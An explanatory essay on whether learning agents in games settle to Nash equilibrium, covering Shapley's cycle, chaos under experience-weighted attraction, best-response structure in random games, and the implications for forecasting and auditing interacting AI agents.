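# Do learning agents that never settle undermine equilibrium predictions about interacting AI systems?

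## What an equilibrium predicts and how learning can fail to reach it

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A *game* consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions, called a *joint action*. Auctions, price wars and hands of poker are all games in this sense. Since the 1950s, the standard way to predict how a game will go has been to look for an equilibrium, a state in which no player has a reason to change strategy alone.

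Many of the players are now computer programs that learn as they go. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets, and they expect agents that adapt while in use to have an edge over agents that cannot. Such programs try actions, see what those actions earn, and adjust. They rarely compute an equilibrium and then play it. The adjustments sometimes lead to an equilibrium, but sometimes they cycle or continue without ever repeating. In those cases, it is unclear what the equilibrium predicts.

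### Equilibrium

A player with a *pure strategy* always takes the same action, while one with a *mixed strategy* chooses at random, with a set probability for each action. A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can gain by changing only their own. It is pure if nobody randomizes and mixed otherwise. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Matching pennies shows why mixed strategies are needed. Two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have won by showing the other face, so the game has no pure equilibrium. In its only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half.

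The definition of an equilibrium doesn't specify how players reach it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, traces much confusion to this. Game theorists treat an equilibrium as a consistency condition, a point at which an account of rational players doesn't contradict itself. People who train agents treat it as a target and count a run as a success if it converges there. Garrido-Merchán thinks Nash equilibrium is a good consistency condition but a bad training target.

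A game may also have several equilibria. Suppose a couple want to go out together, but one prefers opera and the other football. Garrido-Merchán works out the three equilibria of a standard version of this game. In the two pure equilibria, one partner gets a payoff of 2 and the other gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, they often end up at different events, and each gets 2/3 on average. So we can know that two agents have reached a Nash equilibrium without knowing whether either is doing well.

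### How agents learn

A *learning rule* is the procedure an agent uses to change its strategy in response to past play and payoffs. Three families are common.

A *best response* is the action that earns the most against what the opponent is doing. In *fictitious play*, each player assumes that the opponent will choose each action with a probability equal to its past frequency, and best-responds to those frequencies. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) traces the method to a 1949 proposal by Brown for computing equilibria. Best-response dynamics are the continuous version of fictitious play, in which each strategy moves steadily towards the current best response.

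*Replicator dynamics* come from evolutionary biology. Write $x_s$ for the probability that an agent puts on action $s$, $u_s$ for what that action currently earns, and $\bar{u}$ for the agent's average payoff. Then

$$\dot{x}_s = x_s\,(u_s - \bar{u}),$$

so actions that earn more than average gain probability and the rest lose it. Several algorithms that engineers actually run approach this equation as their steps get smaller.

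An agent using *follow-the-regularized-leader* keeps a running total $y$ of what each action would have earned so far, then picks the mixed strategy $x$ that maximizes $y \cdot x - h(x)$. The regularizer $h$ penalizes putting almost all the probability on one action, which keeps the agent from switching entirely to an action that is only slightly ahead. If $h$ is the usual entropy term, the strategies in continuous time obey the replicator equation.

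Designers usually judge such rules by *regret*, which is how much more the agent would have earned by playing its best single action throughout. A *no-regret* rule drives the average regret per round to zero. Follow-the-regularized-leader does much better in continuous time. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) recall a theorem in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* that caps an agent's total regret at the gap between the largest and smallest values of $h$. With three actions and the entropy term, the cap is ln 3, or about 1.1 units of payoff, however long the game lasts.

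If all players use no-regret rules, the record of their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. When that distribution is the record of past play, a player's gain from committing is exactly its average regret, so the gain disappears as regret falls to zero. This guarantee applies only to the record and leaves the strategies themselves almost unconstrained.

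### Shapley's game

In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a small game in which fictitious play never reaches the equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, say the result upended the common belief at the time that learning was the natural justification for expecting Nash equilibrium. In the version that *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) uses, Row earns 1 when the two actions match. Column earns 1 when its action is one above Row's, with 1 counting as one above 3. Each cell below gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

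| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Both players start on action 1. Row earns 1 and Column earns nothing, so Column moves up to 2, and play is at (1, 2), writing Row's action first. Row now earns nothing, so it matches Column, which gives (2, 2). Column moves up to 3 and Row follows, taking play through (2, 3) to (3, 3). Column then moves from 3 back to 1, giving (3, 1), and Row follows, returning play to (1, 1) after six steps. The sequence then repeats, forming a *best-response cycle* that never reaches the three cells in which both players earn nothing.

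The game has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each action a third of the time. Suppose Row never played action 1 in some equilibrium. Column's action 2 has a positive payoff only against 1, so another action would do better and Column would never play 2. Row would then get nothing from playing 2, and would never play it either. The same step rules out 3, which leaves Row with no action. The argument works from any starting action, so Row must mix over all three, which is optimal only if all three have the same expected payoff. Row's expected payoff from each action is the probability that Column plays it, so Column must play each a third of the time. By the same reasoning, so must Row. The players' actions then match with probability 1/3, and Column's is one ahead of Row's with probability 1/3, so each player's expected payoff is 1/3.

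Suppose the players spend equal time on the six cells of the cycle, as they would if they took turns and each replied to the other's last action. Row scores 1 in three cells and Column scores 1 in the other three, so each averages 1/2. Each of the opponent's actions comes up a third of the time, so a player who committed to a single action would average only 1/3. Since neither player would gain by committing, equal time on the cycle is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It gives both players an average payoff 50% higher than the only Nash equilibrium does.

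In any coarse correlated equilibrium of this game, each player earns at least 1/3, because the opponent must take some action at least a third of the time, and the player could always play the best reply to that action. The two players' payoffs never total more than 1. Agents with no-regret rules must therefore each average between 1/3, which is the Nash payoff, and 2/3 in the long run, even if their strategies never settle.

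Fictitious play visits the same six cells, but in longer and longer runs. Shapley proved that the runs grow exponentially, and Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, confirmed the pattern by simulation from Shapley's starting point. A short calculation shows that the growth factor solves $r^3 = r^2 + 1$, so each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and each lap through the six cells takes about ten times as long as the last. By the time a run ends, it accounts for nearly a third of all play so far. Row's average payoff keeps swinging between about 0.41 and 0.59, and the frequencies of the actions never settle.

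Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a repeating sequence of joint actions is stable under best-response dynamics exactly when it is stable under replicator dynamics. Stable here means that play follows the sequence from a whole region of starting points. Shapley's cycle is stable under both, so the failure to settle does not depend on one learning rule or one starting point. The uniform equilibrium is unstable, and fictitious play that begins near it spirals away. A random start, the remedy in Ganzfried's title, cannot work every time, because it may land in the cycle's region.

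Failing to converge need not be bad for the players, either. Biggar and Papadimitriou also discuss Jordan's game, which has three players with two actions each, and where learning follows a six-step cycle too. In one family of versions of this game, the payoffs on the cycle can exceed the equilibrium payoffs by any amount.

### Settling, circling and chaos

People use "converge" for several different things, and the differences decide what anyone can forecast.

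Here, unqualified *convergence* means that the strategies themselves settle to a fixed point. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two agents who earn 3 each if both choose the first action, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. Fictitious play settles on the first action immediately, even when the agents' initial beliefs slightly favour the second, and after 20,000 rounds the frequency of the first action is 0.99997.

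*Convergence on average* is weaker. Garrido-Merchán finds that after 20,000 rounds of fictitious play in matching pennies, both players have played heads with a frequency of 0.5025, very close to the equilibrium value of 0.5. But in any given round each player chooses heads or tails with certainty, and the players keep switching between them in runs of growing length. An agent frozen at round 20,000 and then deployed would play the same side every round and lose every time to an opponent who knew which.

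In a *limit cycle*, play approaches a closed loop of strategies and then repeats it, as best-response dynamics do in Shapley's game. An observer who knows the loop and the current position on it can still predict the next move, but the loop may be hard to notice. Garrido-Merchán warns that a training run's payoff curve can stay flat while the strategies cycle, and that engineers cannot distinguish this from convergence using the metrics they normally log.

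*Chaos* is bounded, non-repeating motion in which tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. It can occur in small games. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) studies the transition from periodic to chaotic behaviour in games the size of Shapley's, and credits Cowan with a chaotic example from 1992. Hammond and colleagues note in a footnote that mathematicians define chaos rigorously only for deterministic systems, while most practical learning algorithms involve chance. They list as a research question how far chaos in the idealized equations carries over to these noisy algorithms.

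### The forecast horizon

How fast do small differences grow? Run the same system twice from starting points a tiny distance $d_0$ apart, and let $d_t$ be the distance between the two paths after $t$ rounds. The *Lyapunov exponent*, written $\lambda$, is the average exponential rate at which they separate, so that

$$d_t \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda t}.$$

*Introduction to chaos and diffusion* formally defines $\lambda$ as the value that $\ln(d_t/d_0)/t$ approaches over a very long run when the initial gap is vanishingly small, and a positive value means chaos.

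The limit on forecasting follows in two lines. An observer who knows the current state to within an error $\delta$ will, after $T$ rounds, be wrong by about $\delta e^{\lambda T}$. The forecast stops being useful when that reaches the largest error the observer can tolerate, $\varepsilon$. Setting the two equal and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

Suppose the exponent is 0.1 per round, the initial error is 0.000001 and the tolerance is 0.1. The ratio of tolerance to error is 100,000, and dividing its natural logarithm, about 11.5, by the exponent gives a horizon of about 115 rounds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only about 69 rounds (ln 1000 divided by 0.1), while halving the exponent would double the horizon to about 230.

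The formula is a first approximation. *Predictability* calls it too naive for realistic systems, because the exponent is a long-run average and errors may grow faster or slower over any short stretch. The exponent also describes only infinitesimal errors, not ones as large as 0.1 in a probability. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos* (2025) reports a more pessimistic convention, that no forecast is meaningful beyond two or three times $1/\lambda$, or 20 or 30 rounds in the example. This is compatible with the formula. Errors grow about twentyfold over 30 rounds, so the convention suits an observer whose initial error is about a twentieth of the tolerance. For an outsider predicting somebody else's trading agent, that is probably more realistic than an initial error of one part in a million.

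### Possible, typical, deployed

Arguments about learning and equilibrium often run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

- *Non-convergence is possible.* Some learning rule fails to settle in some game. One example is enough to prove it, and Shapley supplied one in 1964. Later impossibility theorems extend the point to broad families of rules.
- *Non-convergence is typical of some class of games.* This means nothing until somebody names the class, a way of drawing games from it, and the learning rule. Researchers usually draw the payoffs at random and count how often play settles.
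- *Non-convergence occurs in deployed systems.* Only records of real agents, or tests that closely resemble their working conditions, can establish this.

Hammond and colleagues address all three within a few lines. They write that chaos is possible in a wide range of learning set-ups, that it "can become the norm" as the number of agents increases, and that to their knowledge nobody had seen it in the frontier AI systems of early 2025. They keep these claims separate, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that chaos is the norm among AI agents.

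The step from typical games to deployed systems is the weakest. People choose the rules of an auction house, often with stability in mind, rather than drawing them at random. Many deployed agents also do not learn in the relevant sense. Hammond and colleagues distinguish adaptive agents, whose strategies change, from non-adaptive ones, which act and react with fixed parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Results about learning rules apply directly only to adaptive agents. But if a cycling system can produce a flat payoff curve, the lack of reported cycles is only weak evidence that there are none.

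### What people want from a prediction

How much a failure to settle matters depends on what the prediction is for. A firm that wants to know next week's prices needs to forecast their path. In a chaotic market, it can do so only up to the limit given by the horizon formula, though it may still learn the range prices will move within.

An auditor needs a standard to judge behaviour against and some assurance that behaviour seen in a test will persist. When two agents use fictitious play in Shapley's game, a run of one repeated joint action that ends around round 10,000 has lasted some 3,200 rounds. An auditor who watched 500 rounds in the middle of that run might well conclude, wrongly, that the agents had settled. Model cards, the standard summaries of how developers built a model and how it performs, do not help much, because they describe single systems frozen before release, as Hammond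 and colleagues note.

Whether others can reproduce a paper's results depends on which quantity it reports. Computers ordinarily store numbers with a relative rounding error of around $10^{-16}$. With that initial error, an exponent of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula implies that two machines that round differently will disagree after about 345 rounds, even with identical code and starting values. They could still agree closely on long-run averages.

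### Destabilising dynamics in reports on AI risk

Reports on the risks of multi-agent AI discuss these problems as "instability", though not all in the same sense. Hammond and colleagues give the broadest account. They list "destabilising dynamics" as one of seven risk factors and treat a group of adaptive agents as a dynamical system whose variables are the agents' strategies. The dynamics they list are feedback loops, cycles, chaos, phase transitions (abrupt changes in overall behaviour after a small outside change, such as the arrival of new agents) and distributional shift, in which an agent meets behaviour unlike anything in its training because the other agents have changed. They add that cycles need not be harmful in themselves, but are a problem when a system's good properties depend on reaching the equilibrium, as they do in some auctions.

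Their main real-world case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost roughly a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The crash is good evidence of fast feedback loops between automated traders, but not of learning agents that cycle or become chaotic.

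*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, uses "destabilising dynamics" more narrowly, to mean cases where many agents respond to the same signal at once and their combined action disrupts the environment they share. Its hypothetical example is a market for insurance or energy in which software shops on behalf of consumers. One seller trims its price and a crowd of buying agents switches to it. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, the agents move to the next cheapest seller, and the same thing happens there. The example has the structure of Shapley's game, in that each side's sensible response gives the other a reason to change.

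*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the corresponding term *multi-agent stability* for resilience to failures that arise from interaction itself, through poor coordination, feedback loops or faults that cascade from agent to agent. Bengio and colleagues count it among the newest principles in the governance of AI agents, and they ask organisations that deploy agents to test them together, even when each has passed its own evaluation. Their examples mostly concern errors and attacks that spread, which is a different problem from strategies that never settle. A cascade starts with something going wrong, but strategies can fail to settle even when both players reply correctly at every step, as they do in Shapley's game.

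The proposed controls target speed and synchrony. Reid and colleagues recommend mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, and circuit breakers that slow or pause a market when too many agents move at once. Hammond and colleagues add limits on the size and frequency of learning updates. In a game like Shapley's, a delay would slow the cycle without ending it, but would give people more time to notice and step in.

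## Randomly generated games: how often learners settle

Learning can fail to settle in Shapley's game. To find out how often this happens across games, researchers count the failures in thousands of *random games*. A computer draws each game's payoffs from a probability distribution, and the payoffs stay fixed while the players learn.

Researchers who have studied how often learners settle in randomly generated games have reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Some found that chaos becomes the norm as the number of players grows. Others proved that a very simple learning rule is certain to find a pure equilibrium in almost every many-player game that has one. Both results hold up, but they concern different learning rules and sets of games, and very different timescales.

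### A rule with adjustable memory

Most of the evidence for chaos comes from *experience-weighted attraction*, a learning rule that Camerer and Ho introduced and that fits the way people learn simple games in the laboratory fairly well. The player keeps a score $Q_i$, called an attraction, for each action $i$. In the version that matters here, the player updates every score after each round and turns the scores into probabilities:

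$$Q_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i + u_i, \qquad x_i = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k}}.$$

Here $u_i$ is what action $i$ would earn on average against the opponents' current strategies, and $\alpha$ is the rate of memory loss. At $\alpha = 0$ the player weighs all past rounds equally, and the rule becomes replicator dynamics in the limit of small steps. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the weight of a round halves about every 69 rounds, and at $\alpha = 1$ only the latest round counts. The *intensity of choice*, $\beta$, sets how strongly the player favours actions with high scores. At $\beta = 0$ the player ignores the scores and picks at random.

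If play comes to rest, each score stops at $u_i/\alpha$, so the probability of action $i$ is proportional to $e^{(\beta/\alpha)u_i}$. This resting point isn't quite a Nash equilibrium, because inferior actions keep some probability, but it gets closer to one as $\alpha/\beta$ falls. Agents therefore have to remember well and respond sharply to settle near a Nash equilibrium, but agents with those settings tend not to settle at all.

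### Two players with fifty actions

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011; journal version 2013), Galla and Farmer simulated two players with 50 actions each. They varied the memory loss and the correlation between the players' payoffs, $\Gamma$. The game is zero-sum at $\Gamma = -1$, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and the payoffs are unrelated at $\Gamma = 0$.

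Both strategies settled when memories were short and the game was close to zero-sum, but mostly didn't when memories were long and the players' payoffs were unrelated. Some runs ended in limit cycles and many were chaotic, with the players abandoning an action for long stretches and then suddenly favouring it. In the most extreme example, an action's probability fell to $10^{-72}$ between bursts of heavy use.

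Galla and Farmer also estimated how many independent directions the chaotic motion had, which affects whether it can be forecast from data. An observer can search the record for a moment like the present one and see what happened next, but this works only if there are few directions. With dozens, a record of any practical length almost never contains a close match. Much of the chaos they found was too high-dimensional to forecast this way, and they conjectured that some games are unlearnable, in the sense that every learning algorithm would end up in such chaos. They had tested only one learning rule, so the conjecture goes far beyond their evidence. They had firmer evidence that, in the chaotic runs, calm periods alternated with bursts of large swings in payoffs, much as they do in financial markets. An observer who can't predict the path of play may therefore still be able to predict something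 about how volatile it will be.

Pooled data from laboratory experiments with people suggest a ratio $\alpha/\beta$ of about 0.03, a memory long enough that games that are not zero-sum would fall in or near the chaotic region. But the people in those experiments had only a handful of actions, and Galla and Farmer warn against applying the number to large games. Whoever configures a software agent chooses its ratio.

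### Adding players

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the experiment to more than two players in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. They found that the region of settings in which play always converges to one fixed point shrinks as the number of players grows, and vanishes as that number approaches infinity.

The 2016 preprint of the paper gives a formula for the edge of that region when payoffs are unrelated and each player has very many actions. With $p$ players, the fixed point is stable only if

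$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and $\beta$ is in units that allow for the size of the game. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred. Agents with fixed settings will therefore lose stability once enough others join the game. Even zero-sum games lose their protection. With two players they are stable as soon as there is any memory loss at all, but with three or more they too have a chaotic region.

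For any finite number of players, enough forgetting still restores convergence. If an action's expected payoff is one standard deviation above average, the preprint's formulas imply that an agent at the threshold plays it $e^{1/\sqrt{p-1}}$ times as often as an average action. This ratio is 2.7 with two players, 1.4 with ten and 1.1 with a hundred. In a large group, agents that are guaranteed to settle therefore do so by hardly responding to payoffs, and the point they reach can be far from a Nash equilibrium.

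The many-player result rests more on calculation than on simulation. A game with ten players and ten actions each has a hundred billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues simulated at most five players, with four actions each. The simulated boundary matched the formula well for two players with 50 actions, but only roughly for five players with four actions. The calculation also shows only where the fixed point stops being stable, so they used simulations to find what replaces it. The preprint reports that extensive computations of Lyapunov exponents mostly indicated chaos, but it does not include the exponents.

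Chaos also needs some conflict of interest. When the players' payoffs were positively correlated and memories were long, play settled, but at one of many fixed points depending on where it started. An outsider who didn't know the starting point still couldn't predict the result. In one three-player run with weakly positive correlation, play looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled at a fixed point, so whether an auditor judged the system unstable or settled would have depended on when they looked.

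### Predicting failure from the best responses

All of this concerns one family of learning rules. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019) proposed that a feature of the game itself, its pattern of best responses, could predict when many different rules would fail to settle.

Imagine that two players take turns, each giving the best response to the other's last action. If no payoffs tie, play must end either at a pure equilibrium or in a best-response cycle. Pangallo and colleagues estimate how often it ends in a cycle by

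$$F = \frac{C}{C + n_1},$$

where $C$ is the number of each player's actions that lie on cycles and $n_1$ is the number of pure equilibria. They illustrate this with a game in which each player has four actions and these best responses:

| Opponent's action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row's best response** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Column's best response** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Both players start on action 1, and Column moves first. Column switches to 2, Row follows, Column goes back to 1, and Row follows again. They are back where they started, so this is a cycle that uses two of each player's actions. The game also has a pure equilibrium in which both play action 3. With $C = 2$ and $n_1 = 1$, the predicted failure rate is 2/3.

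This estimate can be checked by hand. If Column moves first, only Row's starting action matters. Play enters the cycle from 1, 2 or 4 and goes to the equilibrium from 3, so it fails to settle in three cases out of four. If Row moves first, only Column's starting action matters. Play then enters the cycle from 1 or 2 but not from 3 or 4, because Row answers a 4 with a 3, so it fails to settle in two cases out of four. With a random start and a random first mover, the true failure rate is 5/8, a little below the estimate. The formula leaves out actions that lie on neither a cycle nor an equilibrium, such as the two 4s here, on the assumption that their effects average out over many games.

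Real learners don't take turns giving exact best responses, so the interesting question was whether $F$ would predict the behaviour of other rules. Pangallo and colleagues tried six:

- a form of reinforcement learning in which players repeat actions that paid better than they had come to expect
- fictitious play
- replicator dynamics
- experience-weighted attraction
- a noisy version of experience-weighted attraction, in which players see one sampled action at a time
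- *level-k learning*, in which each player predicts the opponent's next adjustment and responds to that.

They generated 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player and ran every rule from 100 random starting points in each game. They grouped the games by their cycles and pure equilibria, and compared each group's predicted failure rate with its simulated rate. The weighted R-squared, the share of the variation between groups that the prediction accounts for, was above 0.75 for all six rules in the 2018 preprint and at least 0.78 in the published version.

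That is impressive for a measure that ignores the size of every payoff. But the result is about averages over groups of games, and Pangallo and colleagues say the measure can't give the probability of convergence in a particular game. Convergence under one learning rule also coincided with convergence under another only about 60% of the time. Fictitious play converged more often than predicted because it can reach mixed equilibria, where alternating best responses cannot stop.

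Near-ties between payoffs also affect whether learners settle. In the four-action example, when Row plays 2, Column gets 16 from action 1 and 15 from action 3. A slightly inexact learner may well choose 3, which leads out of the cycle and straight to the equilibrium. Pangallo and colleagues removed near-ties by replacing every best-response payoff with 1 and every other payoff with 0, and the prediction became almost perfect for every rule except fictitious play.

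It is less clear why the prediction works, because play that fails to settle doesn't usually follow the best-response cycles. Experience-weighted attraction typically becomes chaotic, while rules that don't discount past play tend to switch between actions in runs that lengthen exponentially, as fictitious play does in Shapley's game. Pangallo and colleagues hypothesize that cycles are a sign of a more complicated payoff structure.

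### How common are cycles?

Pangallo and colleagues report that about 85% of games with two actions per player and unrelated payoffs have no best-response cycle. This share falls quickly as games grow and players' interests diverge. With 10 actions per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7, it is only 2.7%.

When the players' payoffs are unrelated, the possibilities can be counted exactly. With 30 actions per player, 36% of games have cycles but no pure equilibrium, 48% have both cycles and pure equilibria, and 16% have only pure equilibria. The average value of $F$ is 0.70, so alternating best responses should reach a pure equilibrium about 30% of the time.

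This appears to conflict with Galla and Farmer, who found that nearly zero-sum games settle most easily. The difference is explained by how long the players' memory is. Pangallo and colleagues ran experience-weighted attraction with $\alpha = 0.18$ and an intensity of choice equal to 1 in the units of Sanders and colleagues. The ratio of the two, 0.18, is far below the two-player threshold of 1.6 for unrelated payoffs. When memory is that long, the resting points players can reach are mostly pure equilibria, which competition makes rare. Players with short memory can settle into random mixing, and competition makes this easier.

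Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, prove that a large random two-player game with $n$ actions each and unrelated payoffs has about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$ best-response cycles on average, counting a pure equilibrium as the shortest kind. With a thousand actions each, the average is between three and four. The longest cycle typically has a length of the order of $\sqrt{n}$, and the longer cycles attract most of the play.

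The type of game also matters. If both players always receive the same payoff, learning always ends at a pure equilibrium, and there are about $n/2$ of them. In zero-sum games, pure equilibria are rare. The expected number is $(n!)^2/(2n-1)!$, which for ten actions is about one equilibrium per 9,000 games.

### From random games to real ones

Pangallo and colleagues use an analogy from ecology to explain what these counts can tell us about auctions or markets, which aren't random games. In 1972 Robert May studied ecosystems whose species affected one another at random, and found that they tended to become unstable as they grew. Since many large ecosystems have lasted a very long time, ecologists took May's result as a sign that real ecosystems must differ from random ones in some way, and they have been working out how ever since. One recent proposal is *trophic coherence*, a property of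 how food webs are layered. Random ecosystems become stable when researchers impose it on them.

May's readers knew that real ecosystems persist, but nobody has comparable evidence that real games such as oligopolies, elections or financial markets are at equilibrium. Pangallo and colleagues therefore leave two possibilities open. Either real games with many actions and conflicting interests resemble random ones, and equilibrium describes them poorly, or real games differ from random ones in a way that needs explaining.

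They point out that every two-player game with a fixed payoff table is a possible draw from their distribution. This is true but proves very little, because a possible draw can still be very untypical. Drawing each payoff separately also removes the similarity between neighbouring actions that many real games have. A seller choosing among 100 prices a cent apart will earn nearly the same at neighbouring prices, whereas neighbouring actions in a random game have unrelated payoffs. The seller's problem is therefore much simpler than a random game with the same number of actions. This makes the number of actions a bad guide to whether pricing games settle, though it doesn't show that they do.

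The published version of the paper makes a more useful distinction between games that people design, such as online auctions and internet routing schemes, and games that nobody designs, such as financial markets. A designer can sometimes choose the learning algorithm as well as the rules. The best-known class of stable games is *potential games*, in which a single function of all the players' actions changes by the amount a player gains when that player alone switches actions. The function rises whenever a player gains by switching to a best response, so play can never return to an earlier combination of actions. Economists use potential games as simple models of road traffic.

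Potentialness measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close a game comes to being a potential game. Pangallo and colleagues found that even slightly perturbing a potential game disproportionately increases failures to converge. If that carries over to real systems, a designer can't assume that a market that is almost a potential game will be nearly as stable as one that is exactly a potential game.

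### Ways out of the cycles

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) also uses random games, but challenges the pessimistic picture. It considers *generic* games, in which no player is ever indifferent between two of their own actions. An arrow runs from one joint action to another if a single player can move play from the first to the second by switching to a best response. A pure equilibrium is a joint action with no arrows leading out. A game is *connected* if it has a pure equilibrium and every pure equilibrium can be reached by following arrows from any joint action that isn't itself a pure equilibrium.

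Their main theorem is that when there are many players with few actions each, almost all games with a pure equilibrium are connected. More precisely, there are positive constants $c$ and $\delta$ such that, with $n$ players and at most $\delta\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ actions each, the connected share is at least

$$1 - e^{-cn}.$$

The exceptions become exponentially rare as the number of players grows, the opposite of the trend Sanders and colleagues found. Cycles remain common even so. Johnston and colleagues prove that at most a fraction $e^{-cn2^n}$ of games with a pure equilibrium have no best-response cycle. But in nearly all games with a pure equilibrium, players can leave the cycles.

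At each joint action on the cycle in Shapley's game, only one player wants to switch, and that switch leads to the next joint action on the cycle. In a randomly generated game with 30 players and two actions each, about half the players will want to switch at a typical joint action, and each switch leads to a different joint action.

The proof uses the fact that a typical joint action in a large game has many arrows leading in and many leading out. Johnston and colleagues show that these typical joint actions almost certainly form one huge cluster, in which every member can be reached from every other. Any remaining joint action with at least one arrow out can almost always reach the cluster. A pure equilibrium is a best response for every player, so arrows lead into it from $n$ directions, which is enough to make it reachable from the cluster.

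To get players to follow such a path, Johnston and colleagues rely on *best response with inertia*. Under this rule, each player in each round either switches to a best response to the last round's actions or keeps its current action, choosing between the two with a fixed probability. From any joint action, there is then some chance that the players will move one at a time along a path to an equilibrium. Because the number of joint actions is finite, this chance never falls below some positive minimum. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the players are therefore bound to reach a pure equilibrium, and they stay there.

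Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no rule this simple succeeds in *every* game with a pure equilibrium. The new result is consistent with their theorem and shows that, when there are many players, games in which best response with inertia fails are rare.

### When there are many actions

The theorem applies only when the number of players is large compared with the number of actions. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026), a companion paper by the same four authors, covers the reverse case. They give the example of AI models debating one another in natural language, where each possible statement is an action.

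The result is weaker when the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected then tends to a positive constant, which is about 1.3% for three players and about 0.002% for four. For two players, the share tends to 100%.

Two-player games are different because play can reach a pure equilibrium from only a tiny part of the game. Tracing the arrows backwards from the equilibrium shows why. Each player's arrows into it come from a line of joint actions along which only that player's action changes. Some of those joint actions are themselves the best response on other lines, which lead further back. When there are many actions, each line leads back to $n-1$ others on average, where $n$ is the number of players. With two players the average is one, and a process in which each line leads to one more on average eventually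 dies out. With three players the average is two, and the lines usually spread until they cover nearly the whole game.

So the companion paper's results agree with those of Pangallo and colleagues for two-player games, the only kind they studied. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2023) show in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that when two players have $m$ actions each and $m$ is large, alternating best responses reach a pure equilibrium with probability close to $\sqrt{\pi/m}$. That is 32% for 30 actions, in line with the 30% from the cycle count, and under 6% for a thousand.

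This too depends on the players always choosing their best response. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) reports Amiet and colleagues' finding that two players with many actions reliably reach a pure equilibrium, if one exists, when they move in random order and switch to any action that improves on their current one. Accepting any improvement gives the players several ways to leave each joint action, whereas best responding gives them only one.

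### Who moves next

The order of moves can determine whether learners settle. Heinrich and colleagues compare players who take turns in a fixed rotation with players whose next mover is picked by chance. In their example with three players and two actions each, players in a fixed rotation cycle through the same four joint actions forever, while players moving in random order are certain to reach the equilibrium eventually.

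For large random games the difference is about as extreme as it could be:

| Players | Who moves next | Share of large random games in which best responses reach a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Either arrangement | Falls towards zero as actions increase |
| Three or more | Fixed rotation | Falls towards zero as players or actions increase |
| Three or more | Random choice | About 63%, or nearly every game that has one |

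Wiese and Heinrich (2021), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, had already shown that when players respond in a fixed rotation, the share of games that converge goes to zero as players or actions increase. A fixed rotation gives players fewer chances to leave a cycle than other orders do, so this result does not apply to best responses in general. For 30 players with two actions each, Heinrich and colleagues' upper bound on the share of games that converge under a fixed rotation is less than 4%.

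The agents in the last two rows of the table have the same payoffs and the same best responses, so a developer who staggers software updates in a fixed order could cause cycling that random timing would have avoided. In three-player simulations that mixed fixed and random order, Heinrich and colleagues found that more randomness led to more successes but also to longer searches.

### How both sides can be right

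Part of the disagreement is about learning rules. Agents that use experience-weighted attraction adjust their probabilities smoothly and simultaneously, based on accumulated scores. Players using best response with inertia remember only the last round and jump between pure actions at random moments, and this random timing gets them out of cycles. Johnston and colleagues note that their connectivity result also guarantees success for several other known rules, including some that use only regret or a player's own payoffs. But they do not list experience-weighted attraction, and their theorem gives no reason to think that chaos would disappear from the simulations of Sanders and colleagues.

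The two sides also count different games. Johnston and colleagues leave out every game without a pure equilibrium. Heinrich and colleagues cite a theorem that the share of random games with at least one approaches $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as the number of players or actions grows. Even on the optimistic account, then, best-response play never settles in the other roughly 37% of large random games, because they have no pure equilibrium where it could stop. Someone who hears that simple learning works in "almost all games that have a pure equilibrium" could easily miss this.

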